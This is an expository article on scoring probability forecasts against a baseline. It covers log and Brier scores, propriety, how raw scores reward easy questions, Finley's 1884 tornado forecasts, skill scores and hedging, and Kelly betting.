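# Scoring predictions against a baseline to remove the reward for easy questions

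## Why does paying for correct predictions reward easy questions?

A baseline-relative score measures how much better a forecast did than a reference forecast, or baseline, for the same event. The baseline may be the event's long-run frequency, the average opinion of a crowd, an earlier version of the same model or a rival forecaster's prediction. It is meant to stop forecasters from getting credit for what anybody could have predicted. Meteorologists have argued over such scores since the 1880s, forecasting platforms use them to rank their members, and some researchers now train language models on them.

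That credit becomes a serious problem once forecasters choose their own questions. Suppose a sponsor who wants to encourage discovery hires an agent, which may be a person, a team or a computer program. The agent picks an experiment with two possible results, yes and no, and states the probability p of a yes. After both parties see the result, the sponsor pays the agent according to a score computed from p and the result. The agent is free to pick an experiment whose result nobody needs to learn.

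### Scores, honesty and entropy

The crudest score is accuracy, the share of forecasts that matched the outcome. To compute it, the sponsor has to round each probability to yes or no, so forecasts of 0.6 and 0.99 earn the same when the answer is yes.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the outcome that occurred, measured in nats. An agent that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 scores −0.010 nats if the answer is yes and −4.605 nats if it is no. The best possible score is zero, and an agent that gave the actual outcome a probability of 0 scores minus infinity. The score goes back to a 1951 lecture by the statistician I. J. Good. In the resulting paper, *Rational Decisions* (reprinted as Good, 1992), he proposed a way to encourage accurate probability estimates and noted a connection with information theory.

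G. W. Brier proposed the other common score in 1950, for weather forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.99 scores 0.0001 after a yes and 0.9801 after a no. Some authors reverse the sign, and others add the squared differences for both outcomes, which doubles the score.

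Both scores have a property called propriety. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat a score as a reward that the forecaster wants to maximise, and write S(p, q) for the average reward that a forecast p earns when outcomes follow the probability q. The score is proper if

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. Under a strictly proper score, a forecaster who believes q loses on average by announcing anything else. Payments that look sensible can fail this test. Let the sponsor pay p dollars after a yes and 1 − p dollars after a no. An agent that believes 0.6 then expects 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p dollars, which keeps growing until p = 1, so the agent does best to claim a certainty that it does not have.

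With the log score, an agent that believes q and states p expects

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this expression in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, and that point is the maximum. Honesty therefore pays. The amount that it pays follows by putting q in place of p:

q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) = −H(q).

H(q) is the Shannon entropy of the belief, the standard measure of its uncertainty. It is zero when q is 0 or 1 and highest when q is one half, where it equals ln 2, or 0.693 nats. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025), an elementary introduction to the subject, also shows that the expected log score of a forecaster with correct probabilities is minus the entropy.

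An honest agent's expected pay thus depends only on its own uncertainty. It cannot raise that pay by misreporting its beliefs, but it can by moving to a question about which it is less uncertain. A score therefore creates a reporting incentive, which affects what the agent says about a question it has chosen, and a selection incentive, which affects which question it chooses. Propriety settles only the reporting incentive, because its defining inequality compares two reports on one question. An agent choosing between questions compares S(q, q) on one with S(q′, q′) on another, and the definition places no condition on that comparison. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers et al., 2017) makes the related complaint that when researchers evaluate forecasters, proper scores use only the reported forecasts and leave out which questions a person chose to answer.

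### Four experiments

Four imaginary experiments illustrate the incentive to choose easy questions. In each, the agent's probability is correct, meaning that the answer is yes that often. The baseline is the forecast the sponsor could have had without the agent.

| Experiment | What it turns on | Agent's probability of yes | Baseline's probability of yes | Agent's expected log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
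| A | Something obvious to everyone | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.056 |
| B | The toss of a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| C | Structure that the agent has found and the baseline lacks | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.325 |
| D | A fact that the agent has looked up and the baseline has not | 0.99 | 0.5 | −0.056 |

A and D tie for the best score. C scores worse than both, though it is the experiment worth paying for, since the agent has discovered something about the world that lets it predict with 90% confidence what would otherwise be a coin toss. Only B, where nobody can do better than guess, scores worse than C. The baseline's column doesn't affect the last column, because the raw log score depends only on the agent's probability and the outcome. The sponsor therefore can't tell from the score whether a 0.99 reflects common knowledge or research.

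Log scores are never positive, so an agent free to decline questions would earn the most by answering none. A sponsor would have to add a fixed fee for each question, but this doesn't change how the questions rank. With a fee of 1 nat, A and D each pay 0.944 nats, C pays 0.675 and B pays 0.307. Over a hundred experiments, an agent that repeats A collects about 94 nats without spending any effort on finding structure, while an agent that works on questions like C collects about 68.

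Other scores reward easy questions too. An honest agent's expected Brier score is q(1 − q), which is also worst at one half and best at the two certainties, and accuracy puts the four experiments in the same order. More generally, Gneiting and Raftery prove that for any strictly proper score, the honest forecaster's expected reward, S(q, q), is a strictly convex function of the belief q. Its graph bends upwards everywhere, so its highest point over the range from 0 to 1 is at one of the ends, where the forecaster is certain. An asymmetric score can pay more for a sure yes than for a sure no, and can move the lowest point away from one half. But if the sponsor applies the same strictly proper score to every question, an honest agent expects less from any open question than from the better-paid certainty.

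A sponsor of research needs the convexity. As MacKay explains, it guarantees that a forecaster benefits from further information that refines its estimate. Suppose an agent starts at 0.5 on some question and can carry out a study that will leave it at either 0.9 or 0.1. The study raises its expected log score from −0.693 to −0.325, so the raw score does reward finding things out. But the agent can get −0.056 without any study by dropping the question and taking A instead.

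Easy questions give nobody an advantage when everyone has to answer the same list. MacKay describes the tournaments that the mathematics department at York runs for football championships, in which every player submits probabilities for every match. Some matches are easier to predict than others, but they are easier for all the players, and nobody can gain by skipping the hard ones. When the lists differ, raw scores are no longer comparable. A forecaster who knows only the local climate, and always states the long-run frequency f of rain, has an average Brier score of f(1 − f) (lower is better). That is 0.25 in a town where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 in one where it rains on one day in ten, so the same forecaster scores almost two thirds lower in the drier town without being any more skilled.

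### Finley's tornado forecasts

The best-known case of an impressive score on easy questions dates from 1884, when J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the U.S. Army Signal Corps, made experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. From March to May he used the morning and afternoon weather maps to declare each district favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. In July he published the percentages of correct forecasts, most of which were above 95. In *The Finley Affair*, a history of the resulting dispute, Murphy (1996) pools the 2,803 forecasts as follows.

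| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times, an accuracy of 96.6 per cent. Within two months the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that anyone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2 per cent. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, reports the same table and both percentages. Gilbert objected that Finley's count treated occurrences and non-occurrences as if they were "classed together as of equal difficulty". Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reproduces Gilbert's original text.

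Compared with a constant forecast of "no tornado", each of Finley's warnings that came true added one correct forecast to his total, and each false alarm took one away. He had 28 true warnings and 72 false alarms, so he finished 44 behind. A warning therefore improves accuracy only if it is more likely than not to come true, which is hard to achieve for an event as rare as a tornado in a given district within eight hours. Gilbert claimed that the constant forecast won in every period Finley had published, and Murphy's monthly figures support this for March, April and May as wholes. The one exception was the eight-hour forecasts for May, in which eight of Finley's ten warnings came true and he was right 550 times out of 558, against 544 for the constant forecast.

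Stephenson also calculates what would have happened if Finley had tossed a coin over each tornado warning and kept only about half of them. The number of tornadoes correctly forecast would have fallen from 28 to 14, but his accuracy would have risen to 97.4 per cent.

Finley's warnings did contain information. If he had issued his hundred warnings at random, about two would have coincided with tornadoes, but 28 did. Mason and Weigel (2009), in *A Generic Forecast Verification Framework for Administrative Purposes*, test his record differently. They pair every occasion with a tornado with every occasion without one and measure how often the forecasts pick out the right one, counting a tie as half a success. Finley scores about 76 per cent, while random guessing and always forecasting "no tornado" both score 50. Commenting on his famous 97 per cent, they note that a simple count of correct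 forecasts reflects how common the event is at least as much as how good the forecasts are.

Finley's schedule included every district whether or not a storm was in sight, so he did not pick his questions for their ease. Most were still like A, and they far outnumbered the few on which his knowledge, partial and uncertain like the agent's in C, made a difference. An agent rewarded for accuracy and free to choose its questions would go further and leave out the stormy districts altogether. The critics of the 1880s were concerned with how to judge a forecaster, not with how a forecaster would respond to the measure. Murphy finds no discussion of that response in their papers, and the early reference to it that he cites is Brier's, from 1950.

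H. A. Hazen, a later contributor to the dispute, proposed one remedy in 1892, which was to count neither "certainties" nor "guesses" as proper forecasts. Applied to the four experiments, his rule would exclude A and B, as a sponsor would want. But somebody has to decide beforehand which questions to exclude. A referee who knows no more than the baseline would think C and D were both coin tosses, and would exclude the discovery as well as the guess.

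Gilbert's own remedy kept all the questions and needed no referee. He estimated how many of Finley's tornado warnings would have come true by chance and subtracted that number from the successes. In 1889, H. H. Clayton argued for a more demanding standard. He said people ought to know the climate where they live, so forecasts have value only to the extent that they beat a statement of well-known climatic facts. MacKay later called this standard the "forecaster to beat". The sponsor and the agent can apply it by writing down the baseline's probability before the experiment runs, scoring it by the same rule on the same outcome, and subtracting the baseline's score from the agent's.

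## How is a forecast scored against a baseline, and does honesty still pay?

The simplest way to score a forecast against a baseline is to subtract. Write S(p, y) for the score that a forecast p earns when the outcome is y, and let b be the baseline's forecast for the same event. The sponsor pays the agent

S(p, y) − S(b, y).

Under the log score, the agent's score relative to the baseline is ln p(y) − ln b(y), where p(y) and b(y) are the probabilities that the agent and the baseline gave to the outcome that occurred. In experiment C the agent states 0.9 and the baseline 0.5, so the agent scores ln 0.9 − ln 0.5 = 0.588 nats after a yes and −1.609 nats after a no. Lower Brier scores are better, so the Brier version subtracts the agent's score from the baseline's, giving (b − y)² − (p − y)². In experiment C the agent then scores 0.24 after a yes and −0.56 after a no. An agent that copies the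 baseline scores zero under either version, whatever the outcome.

Meteorologists more often publish a ratio, the skill score. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, writes it as

(Af − Ar) / (Ap − Ar),

where Af is the accuracy of the forecasts on whatever measure is in use, Ar is the accuracy of the reference forecasts, and Ap is what somebody who knew every outcome in advance would achieve. The result is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than the reference, and it has no lower limit. Measured by accuracy against the constant forecast of "no tornado", Finley's skill score is (2,708 − 2,752)/(2,803 − 2,752) = −44/51, or about −0.86. On a yes-or-no question a perfect forecast has a Brier score of zero and a log score of zero, and the formula shortens to 1 − Af/Ar.

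Skill scores are headline measures at both the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the UK Met Office. Gneiting and Raftery explain that atmospheric scientists introduced them to separate a forecaster's performance from the predictability of the weather. In the previous section, a forecaster who knew only the climate had a Brier score of 0.25 in the wetter town and 0.09 in the drier one. An improvement of 0.01 is the same plain difference in both towns, but it is 4 per cent of what a perfect forecast would gain in the wetter town and 11 per cent in the drier one.

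### Subtracting the baseline

Subtraction has no effect on the reporting incentive, provided that the agent cannot affect the baseline. Suppose the agent believes that the probability of a yes is q and is thinking of reporting p. Its expected pay is

q[S(p, yes) − S(b, yes)] + (1 − q)[S(p, no) − S(b, no)] = S(p, q) − S(b, q),

where S(p, q), as before, is the average score of a forecast p when outcomes follow q. The second term does not contain p. If the agent changes its report from p to p′, its expected pay changes by S(p′, q) − S(p, q), which is the same amount as if there were no baseline. So if S is strictly proper, the agent still does best to report q and nothing else. Gneiting and Raftery state the general fact that a proper score stays proper when one adds to it a function of the outcome alone, as long as that function has a finite average. For the log score, this means that the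 baseline must not give a probability of zero to anything the agent thinks possible.

The Brier score shows how the parts fit together. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, prove that the score is proper by splitting it in two: if outcomes follow q, a forecast p has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Applying this to the agent and to the baseline, and subtracting, gives the agent an expected pay of

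(b − q)² − (p − q)².

The first square is what the agent expects to gain from information the baseline lacks, and the second is its penalty for misreporting. An agent that believes 0.5 and faces a baseline of 0.2 expects a score of 0.09 if it reports honestly and a score of 0 if it reports 0.2.

The agent does not need to know the baseline b for any of this to hold. The sponsor can keep b secret, change it from one question to the next, or take it from a forecaster who knows more than the agent. If seeing b first changes the agent's belief, its best report is the new belief. However, the agent's report must not affect b, which rules out using a crowd average that includes the agent's own forecast.

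The sponsor also has to penalize the agent for scoring below the baseline. Suppose the sponsor paid the difference when it was positive and nothing when it was negative. Under the log score, an agent that believes 0.5 and faces a baseline of 0.5 would then earn nothing by being honest. If it claimed to be certain of a yes, it would gain ln 2 = 0.693 nats half the time and lose nothing the other half, for an expected gain of 0.347 nats. Losses like the 1.609 nats that the agent in C incurs after a no remove this incentive to overstate confidence.

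A fixed fee is a special case of subtracting a baseline's score. If the sponsor's fee for each question is ln 2, the agent receives ln p(y) + ln 2 = ln p(y) − ln ½, which is its score relative to a baseline that always assigns probability one half. Later writers credit I. J. Good with a fee for yes-or-no events, 1 + log₂ p(y), which is the same quantity in bits. According to Bröcker and Smith, Good also suggested that the UK Met Office's funding should vary with its log score. Like any fixed fee, a baseline of one half leaves the four experiments in the same order. The baseline has to vary from question to question to change which one the agent prefers.

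### Dividing by the baseline's score

The ratio can make honesty unprofitable. Suppose the sponsor computes a Brier skill score on each question separately and pays the agent

1 − (p − y)² / (b − y)².

Let the baseline be 0.2. Its own Brier score, which is the divisor, is 0.64 after a yes and 0.04 after a no. An agent that believes q = 0.5 wants to make the expected value of the fraction as small as possible:

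0.5(1 − p)²/0.64 + 0.5p²/0.04.

The slope of this expression in p is −(1 − p)/0.64 + p/0.04. It is zero when 0.64p = 0.04(1 − p), which gives p = 0.04/0.68 = 1/17, or about 0.06. The agent therefore gets its best expected score by reporting a chance of about 6%, even though it believes the chance is 50%.

| Report | Skill score after a yes | Skill score after a no | Expected skill score | Expected Brier difference |
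|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.61 | −5.25 | −2.32 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 (copies the baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.06 (best for the skill score) | −0.38 | 0.91 | 0.26 | −0.10 |

An agent with better information than the baseline therefore expects to lose heavily by revealing it. Because the divisor is sixteen times smaller after a no than after a yes, an error of a given size costs sixteen times as much after a no, and the agent protects itself by leaning towards no. The same calculation for any belief and any baseline gives

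p/(1 − p) = [q/(1 − q)] × [b/(1 − b)]².

So the agent does best to report the odds it believes multiplied by the square of the baseline's odds. This distorts its report unless the baseline is one half. Against a baseline of 0.2, an agent that agrees with the baseline does best to report 0.015, and an agent must be more than 94 per cent sure of a yes before its best report is above one half.

Meteorologists call this hedging. Jolliffe (2008), in *The impenetrable hedge*, gives the usual definition, that a forecaster hedges whenever the forecast differs from their judgement. In ordinary speech hedging makes a statement less definite, but the agent here hedges by sounding far surer than it is. Jolliffe's slides for a talk, *Playing the score*, put two remarks from a 1967 paper by Murphy and Epstein side by side. One is that meteorologists should not hedge, because their probabilities ought to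 express their true beliefs. The other is that meteorologists whose forecasts are scored can be expected to hedge to get the best possible score, and should. Jolliffe observes that both remarks can hold if the scorers use only scores that hedging cannot improve.

In *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* (1973), Murphy compared two standardised versions of the Brier score, one defined on individual forecasts and one on whole collections, and showed that both are improper. The individual version may encourage considerable hedging, while the collective version generally encourages only a little, and less as the collection grows. Murphy considered the collective version approximately strictly proper for collections of about 100 forecasts or more.

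Pooling questions quickly brings the agent's best report closer to its belief. Suppose, extending the example, that the agent believes 0.5 and the baseline states 0.2 on each of several independent questions, and the sponsor divides the agent's total Brier score by the baseline's total, D. The agent's best report on every question is then the expected value of y/D divided by the expected value of 1/D. This is 0.06 with one question, as before, 0.14 with two, 0.445 with ten and 0.496 with a hundred. With more questions, each answer has less influence on D, which stays close to its average however any one question turns out. A sponsor who pays separately for each question doesn't get this benefit.

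Whether a skill score is proper depends on whether its divisor varies with the outcomes. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the reference score is a constant if it comes from separate data, such as the climate records of earlier decades. Dividing by a positive constant doesn't change which report is best, so the skill score is proper for a sample of any size. In practice, forecasters often estimate the climate from the same sample they are scoring, and the skill score is then proper only in the limit of a large sample. S. J. Mason claimed in 2004 that the Brier skill score is proper when the reference is the sample's own climate, but Gneiting and Raftery reject the claim, as do Jolliffe and Stephenson. In an earlier talk, *Incompatibility of equitability and propriety for the Brier score*, Jolliffe and Stephenson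 had themselves called the skill score strictly proper without any condition on the reference.

Bröcker and Smith defend propriety because an improper score can rank a wrong forecast above the distribution from which the outcomes really come, even when no forecaster is trying to exploit the score. A sponsor who used the per-question skill score to compare two computer models would prefer the one that forecast 0.06 to the one that correctly forecast 0.5. Wheatcroft adds that if a model's parameters are tuned to such a score, they will converge on the wrong values.

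Propriety has a price, which is the main subject of Jolliffe and Stephenson's paper. Forecasters would also like a score to be equitable, meaning that all unskilled forecasts earn the same on average, so that somebody who always says 0.3 does as well as somebody who always says 0.7. Let S₁(p) and S₀(p) be the scores of a report p after a yes and after a no, and let f be the event's long-run frequency. A forecaster who always says p averages

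f S₁(p) + (1 − f) S₀(p).

Equitability requires this to be the same for every p, so the ratio of the two slopes, S₀′(p)/S₁′(p), must always equal −f/(1 − f). Propriety requires the expected score of an agent with belief q to have zero slope at p = q, whatever q is. The same ratio must therefore equal −p/(1 − p), which changes with p, so no score can meet both requirements. The proof covers scores that are averages over separate questions, but Jolliffe and Stephenson suspect that the result holds more widely, and they choose propriety over equitability.

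A baseline-relative score of zero therefore has no absolute meaning. An ignorant agent that always gives a rare event a probability of 0.7 will score far below zero, but it can raise its score to zero by copying the event's frequency from an almanac. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best unskilled forecast, which would make that forecast the baseline.

### Wheatcroft's objections to the ratio

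Wheatcroft would drop skill scores for probability forecasts altogether, and only part of his case has to do with honesty.

Wheatcroft objects to using the perfect score, Ap, in the denominator. Ap is the score of somebody who knew the outcome in advance, which is impossible in most fields. Small errors in measuring the present state of the atmosphere grow with time, so even a flawless weather model can offer only probabilities. He argues that the same is true of a football match unless the forecaster can observe the exact state of the world. Suppose the best possible forecast of some event is 0.7 and the baseline is 0.5. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.25, so over many such events the best possible forecaster gets a skill score of 1 − 0.21/0.25 = 0.16. A reader would naturally conclude that there was plenty of room for improvement, though there is none. Wheatcroft says it would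 be more useful to replace Ap with the score of a perfect probability forecast, but nobody knows what that score is. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, the log score has no finite best value, so the ratio is uninformative.

The ratio is also biased in small samples, which Wheatcroft proves with forecasts of a number. Two forecasters each predict N outcomes. Each prediction is a random draw from a normal distribution centred on the true outcome, with a variance of 1, so neither forecaster is better than the other and a fair measure should average zero. The skill score based on mean squared error is

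1 − (mean squared error of the forecaster) / (mean squared error of the reference).

The fraction follows a standard statistical distribution, the F distribution with N and N degrees of freedom, whose mean is N/(N − 2). The expected skill score is therefore

1 − N/(N − 2) = −2/(N − 2).

With ten forecasts, a forecaster exactly as good as the reference has an expected skill score of −0.25 rather than 0. With a hundred, it is −0.02. With one or two, the ratio of the forecaster's mean squared error to the reference's has an infinite mean. The bias arises because the skill score divides by the reference's error. A lucky run for the reference can make that error very small and push the score far below zero, while an unlucky run can never raise the score above 1. The difference between the two mean squared errors averages exactly zero for any number of forecasts.

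Wheatcroft finds the same pattern in a simulation with probability forecasts. For each event he drew two forecasts at random between 0 and 1, chose one at random to be the true probability, and generated the outcome from it, so the two sets of forecasts were equally useful on average. The skill-score forms of the Brier score and the log score were both biased in small samples, while the plain differences in score showed no sign of bias. An analyst can resample the differences to test whether one forecaster is better than another, but an analyst who resamples skill scores will conclude too often that the reference is better.

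Turning the log score into a ratio also hides how much probability the agent gained over the baseline. A difference between log scores is an amount of information, and it converts directly into probability. An average gain of 0.194 nats means that the agent gave about 21 per cent more probability than the baseline to what happened, taking the geometric mean over the questions. If the baseline averaged −0.693 nats, that gain is a skill score of 0.28. But if the baseline averaged −0.1 nats, a gain of only 0.028 nats, or about 3 per cent more probability, produces the same skill score. Wheatcroft objects that nobody can recover the gain in probability from the skill score alone. An agent that chooses its own questions can also get the same reward for a much smaller gain by choosing an easier question.

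These objections matter less when more forecasts are scored together. A weather service that scores thousands can ignore a bias of −2/(N − 2), and Murphy's result means it needn't worry much about hedging either. Both problems are worst for a sponsor who pays after every experiment, because then N = 1.

### Proper rules with a baseline inside

It is possible to standardise a score without spoiling it, and Murphy had already identified versions of the Brier score in 1973 that are standardised and strictly proper. One method is to fix the divisor before the outcome is known. The baseline's own forecast implies an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), so the sponsor can pay

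[(b − y)² − (p − y)²] / [b(1 − b)].

On any one question, this score is the plain difference multiplied by a constant, so an honest forecast still has the highest expected score. With a baseline of 0.2, the divisor is 0.16 whether the answer is yes or no, and an honest agent with a belief of 0.5 expects a score of 0.09/0.16 ≈ 0.56.

In *Evaluating Probabilities*, Winkler (1994) developed a family of scoring rules for this purpose. The usual symmetric rules give an honest forecaster the lowest expected score at a forecast of 0.5, even when that forecast is bold. If it rains on one day in ten, forecasting 0.5 takes real knowledge, while anyone can get 0.1 from past weather records. Winkler's asymmetric rules are meant to measure skill better and to make scores from different situations more comparable. He applied a quadratic version to a large set of rain forecasts by the U.S. National Weather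 Service.

A quadratic rule of this kind starts from the same difference, (b − y)² − (p − y)², and divides it by (1 − b)² if the agent's report is at or above the baseline and by b² if it is below. The agent scores 0 for copying the baseline and 1 for predicting the correct outcome with certainty. The rule is still proper even though the divisor now depends on the agent's report. Suppose the agent's belief q is above b. The divisor is constant for reports above the baseline, so the best of these is q, with an expected score of (q − b)²/(1 − b)². Any report below the baseline is further from q than b is, so its expected score is negative. The same argument works in reverse for beliefs below b. The honest agent's expected score is lowest at q = b, where it is zero, and rises to 1 at q = 0 and q = 1.

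In the example with a belief of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.2, the rule divides by 0.64 after either outcome because the honest agent reports a probability above the baseline. The agent scores 0.61 after a yes, the same as under the per-question skill score, and −0.33 after a no, compared with −5.25 under the skill score. Its expected score is 0.14.

Winkler later worked with V. R. R. Jose and R. F. Nau on families of scores in which the baseline is a full probability distribution over any number of outcomes. In a power family of this kind, an agent that reports p against a baseline b receives

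[(p(y)/b(y))^(β−1) − 1]/(β − 1) − (M − 1)/β,

where M is the average of (p/b)^(β−1) over all the possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's own probabilities, and β is a number that the sponsor picks. The first part rewards the agent for giving the actual outcome more probability than the baseline gave it. The second part is a charge that depends only on the report and the baseline, and it removes the profit from exaggeration. Copying the baseline earns zero for every β. As β approaches 1 the charge vanishes and the formula becomes ln p(y) − ln b(y), the plain log difference. With β = 2 and two outcomes, it is half of the Brier difference divided by b(1 − b). The subtracted log score and the standardised Brier score are therefore two members of one family, all of them proper. *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation* deals with baselines for ordered outcomes,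 such as bands of temperature, where a near miss deserves more credit than a wide one.

All these rules make honesty the best policy on a given question, but they differ widely in how much they reward different questions. Suppose an agent can correctly say 0.999 where the baseline says 0.99. The expected reward under the plain Brier difference is 0.00008, compared with 0.16 for experiment C. Dividing by b(1 − b) raises these figures to 0.008 and 0.64. Under the quadratic rule with two divisors they are 0.81 and 0.64, so an agent free to choose would answer the near-certain question instead of experiment C.

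## Which questions pay once the baseline is subtracted?

Honesty is still the best policy after the subtraction, so an agent choosing between questions can plan on reporting what it believes. Let p stand for both its belief and its report. The agent gives a yes the probability p, so its expected log score relative to the baseline is

p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − b)].

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from b, written D(p||b). It is zero when the agent agrees with the baseline and positive otherwise, and for a given p it grows as b moves away from p in either direction. Exchanging p and b can change its value, so it is not an ordinary distance. For example, D(0.9||0.5) is 0.368 and D(0.5||0.9) is 0.511. Under the Brier score, an honest agent expects (p − b)², which stays the same when p and b are exchanged.

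The agent's best choice under either rule is the question on which it thinks the baseline most wrong. How uncertain the agent is no longer matters by itself. The four experiments now look like this:

| Experiment | Agent | Baseline | Raw log score (nats) | Log gain over baseline (nats) | Brier gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, obvious to everyone | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.056 | 0 | 0 |
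| B, fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| C, structure the agent has found | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.325 | 0.368 | 0.16 |
| D, a fact the agent has looked up | 0.99 | 0.5 | −0.056 | 0.637 | 0.24 |

A hundred repetitions of A now score zero, while a hundred questions like C score about 37 nats. A scores above zero again if the baseline is too crude to include what everybody knows. Pure noise also scores zero, since nobody can forecast a coin flip better than the baseline does. But D still scores higher than C, because both have a baseline of 0.5 and subtracting the same amount from each leaves their order unchanged. An agent with private access to facts can deliberately exploit D's advantage.

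The new rule also rewards an agent for finding that the baseline is overconfident, which the raw score discourages. Suppose the baseline gives a treatment a 90 per cent chance of working, and the agent has found that the chance is really 50 per cent. The raw score ranks this question last, tied with B. Its score relative to the baseline is 0.511 nats, higher than C's.

### Rare events

The log and Brier scores rank the four experiments in the same order, but they differ greatly in how much they reward predictions about rare events. Suppose the baseline probability of a dam failing is 0.0001 and the agent believes it is 0.01. The agent's expected gain over the baseline under the log score is 0.01 ln 100 + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.9999), or about 0.036 nats, a tenth of the expected gain from C. Under the Brier score it is 0.0099², or about 0.0001, less than a thousandth of the expected gain from C.

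The agent could instead study a question to which it assigns a probability of 0.6 and the baseline assigns 0.5. Under the log score, this question is worth 0.020 nats, less than the dam question, so the agent prefers to study the dam. Under the Brier score, it is worth 0.01, a hundred times as much as the dam question, so the agent prefers the new question.

The reason is that the Brier score depends on differences between probabilities and the log score on ratios. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that people also intuitively compare small probabilities by their ratios, and that the Brier score over-encourages forecasts of very small or zero probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares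 the two scores on an event with a true probability of 0.001 and, in the Brier score's defence, allows that it may be suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous. Dividing the Brier difference by b(1 − b), as in the standardised version from the previous section, overcorrects, making the dam worth 0.98 and C only 0.64.

A sponsor who chooses the log score for this reason has to be patient. The agent gains 4.605 nats if the dam fails and loses 0.010 if it does not. Even if the agent's probability of 0.01 is correct, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of fifty such dams will fail. In that case the agent loses half a nat, the same as it would if the baseline were correct.

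### The log score as a bet

The log difference is also the result of a bet. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before bookmakers stop taking bets. The teams are evenly matched and the bookmakers offer even money, but the wire sometimes garbles the result. If it is right nine times in ten, the gambler is in the same position as the agent in experiment C.

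Kelly's gambler divides his whole capital between the two outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, 0.9 on one team and 0.1 on the other. A bookmaker whose odds correspond to a probability b(y) returns 1/b(y) dollars for each dollar on the winner, so each game multiplies the gambler's capital by p(y)/b(y). Here that is 1.8 when the wire is right and 0.2 when it is wrong. The logarithms of these factors, 0.588 and −1.609, are the agent's scores in C. The sum of baseline-relative log scores is therefore the logarithm of the factor by which a gambler's capital would have grown. Kelly's formula gives a growth rate of 0.531 bits a game, or 0.368 nats, which is compound growth of about 44 per cent a game.

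The gambler could instead stake everything on whichever team the wire names. That maximises his expected capital, but he is certain to go broke eventually. Kelly proves that in an endless series of bets the proportional gambler will, with probability one, overtake anybody who divides his money in a different fixed way. Kelly uses the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, and he makes no assumption about how much the gambler values money. The argument does depend on reinvestment, so a gambler who is given one dollar a week to bet and can't reinvest his winnings should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return.

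Kelly remarks that the gambler "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets". This is the reporting incentive again, since the best way to split the money depends only on what the gambler believes. But the odds matter a great deal when the gambler is choosing which game to bet on. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) shows that, for a Kelly bettor who thinks the market underrates a horse, a bet on that horse is worth the KL divergence of the bettor's probability from the market's.

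Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, brought the betting argument into weather forecasting. They measure a forecast by its "ignorance", which is minus the log score in bits, and show that a gambler's expected growth rate is the bookmaker's expected ignorance minus the gambler's. They also show that the Brier score can rank the losing bettor's forecast higher. For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.25, and a bookmaker's model gives it 0.05 while a gambler's gives it 0.475. The bookmaker's forecast is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score. But the bookmaker pays back $20 for each $1 staked on an event that happens a quarter of the time, so the gambler's capital grows by 0.118 nats per bet on average.

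Some prediction markets pay their traders by the same formula. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) explains that under the logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who changes the market's forecast receives a multiple of log(new/old), where old and new are the probabilities of the actual outcome before and after the change. The baseline is the previous trader's forecast. Each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score, so the operator pays only for the improvement from the opening forecast to the last one. On a yes-or-no question that opens at 0.5, the operator pays at most ln 2 times the multiple, however many people trade.

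### Sums, averages and limits

The divergence determines what each question is worth, but the agent's choice of questions also depends on how the sponsor combines the scores. Suppose the agent can choose from ten experiments like C and one like D. If the sponsor rewards the sum of the scores, the agent answers all eleven and expects 4.32 nats. If the sponsor rewards the average, the agent answers only D, and the sponsor gets one looked-up fact and no discoveries. The expected average is 0.637 nats with D alone, 0.503 with one C added, and 0.393 with all ten added.

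Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove the general rule that, with Brier scores relative to a crowd, a forecaster who wants a good average should answer only questions on which the expected relative score is better than the average so far. In their example, a crowd gives 5 per cent to an event that the forecaster knows will not happen. They put the gain from saying so at 0.00125 (the plain squared difference is 0.0025), whereas good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more per question. A forecaster with such a record would lower their average by correcting the crowd's error. They point out that the problem disappears if the platform adds up the scores instead of averaging them.

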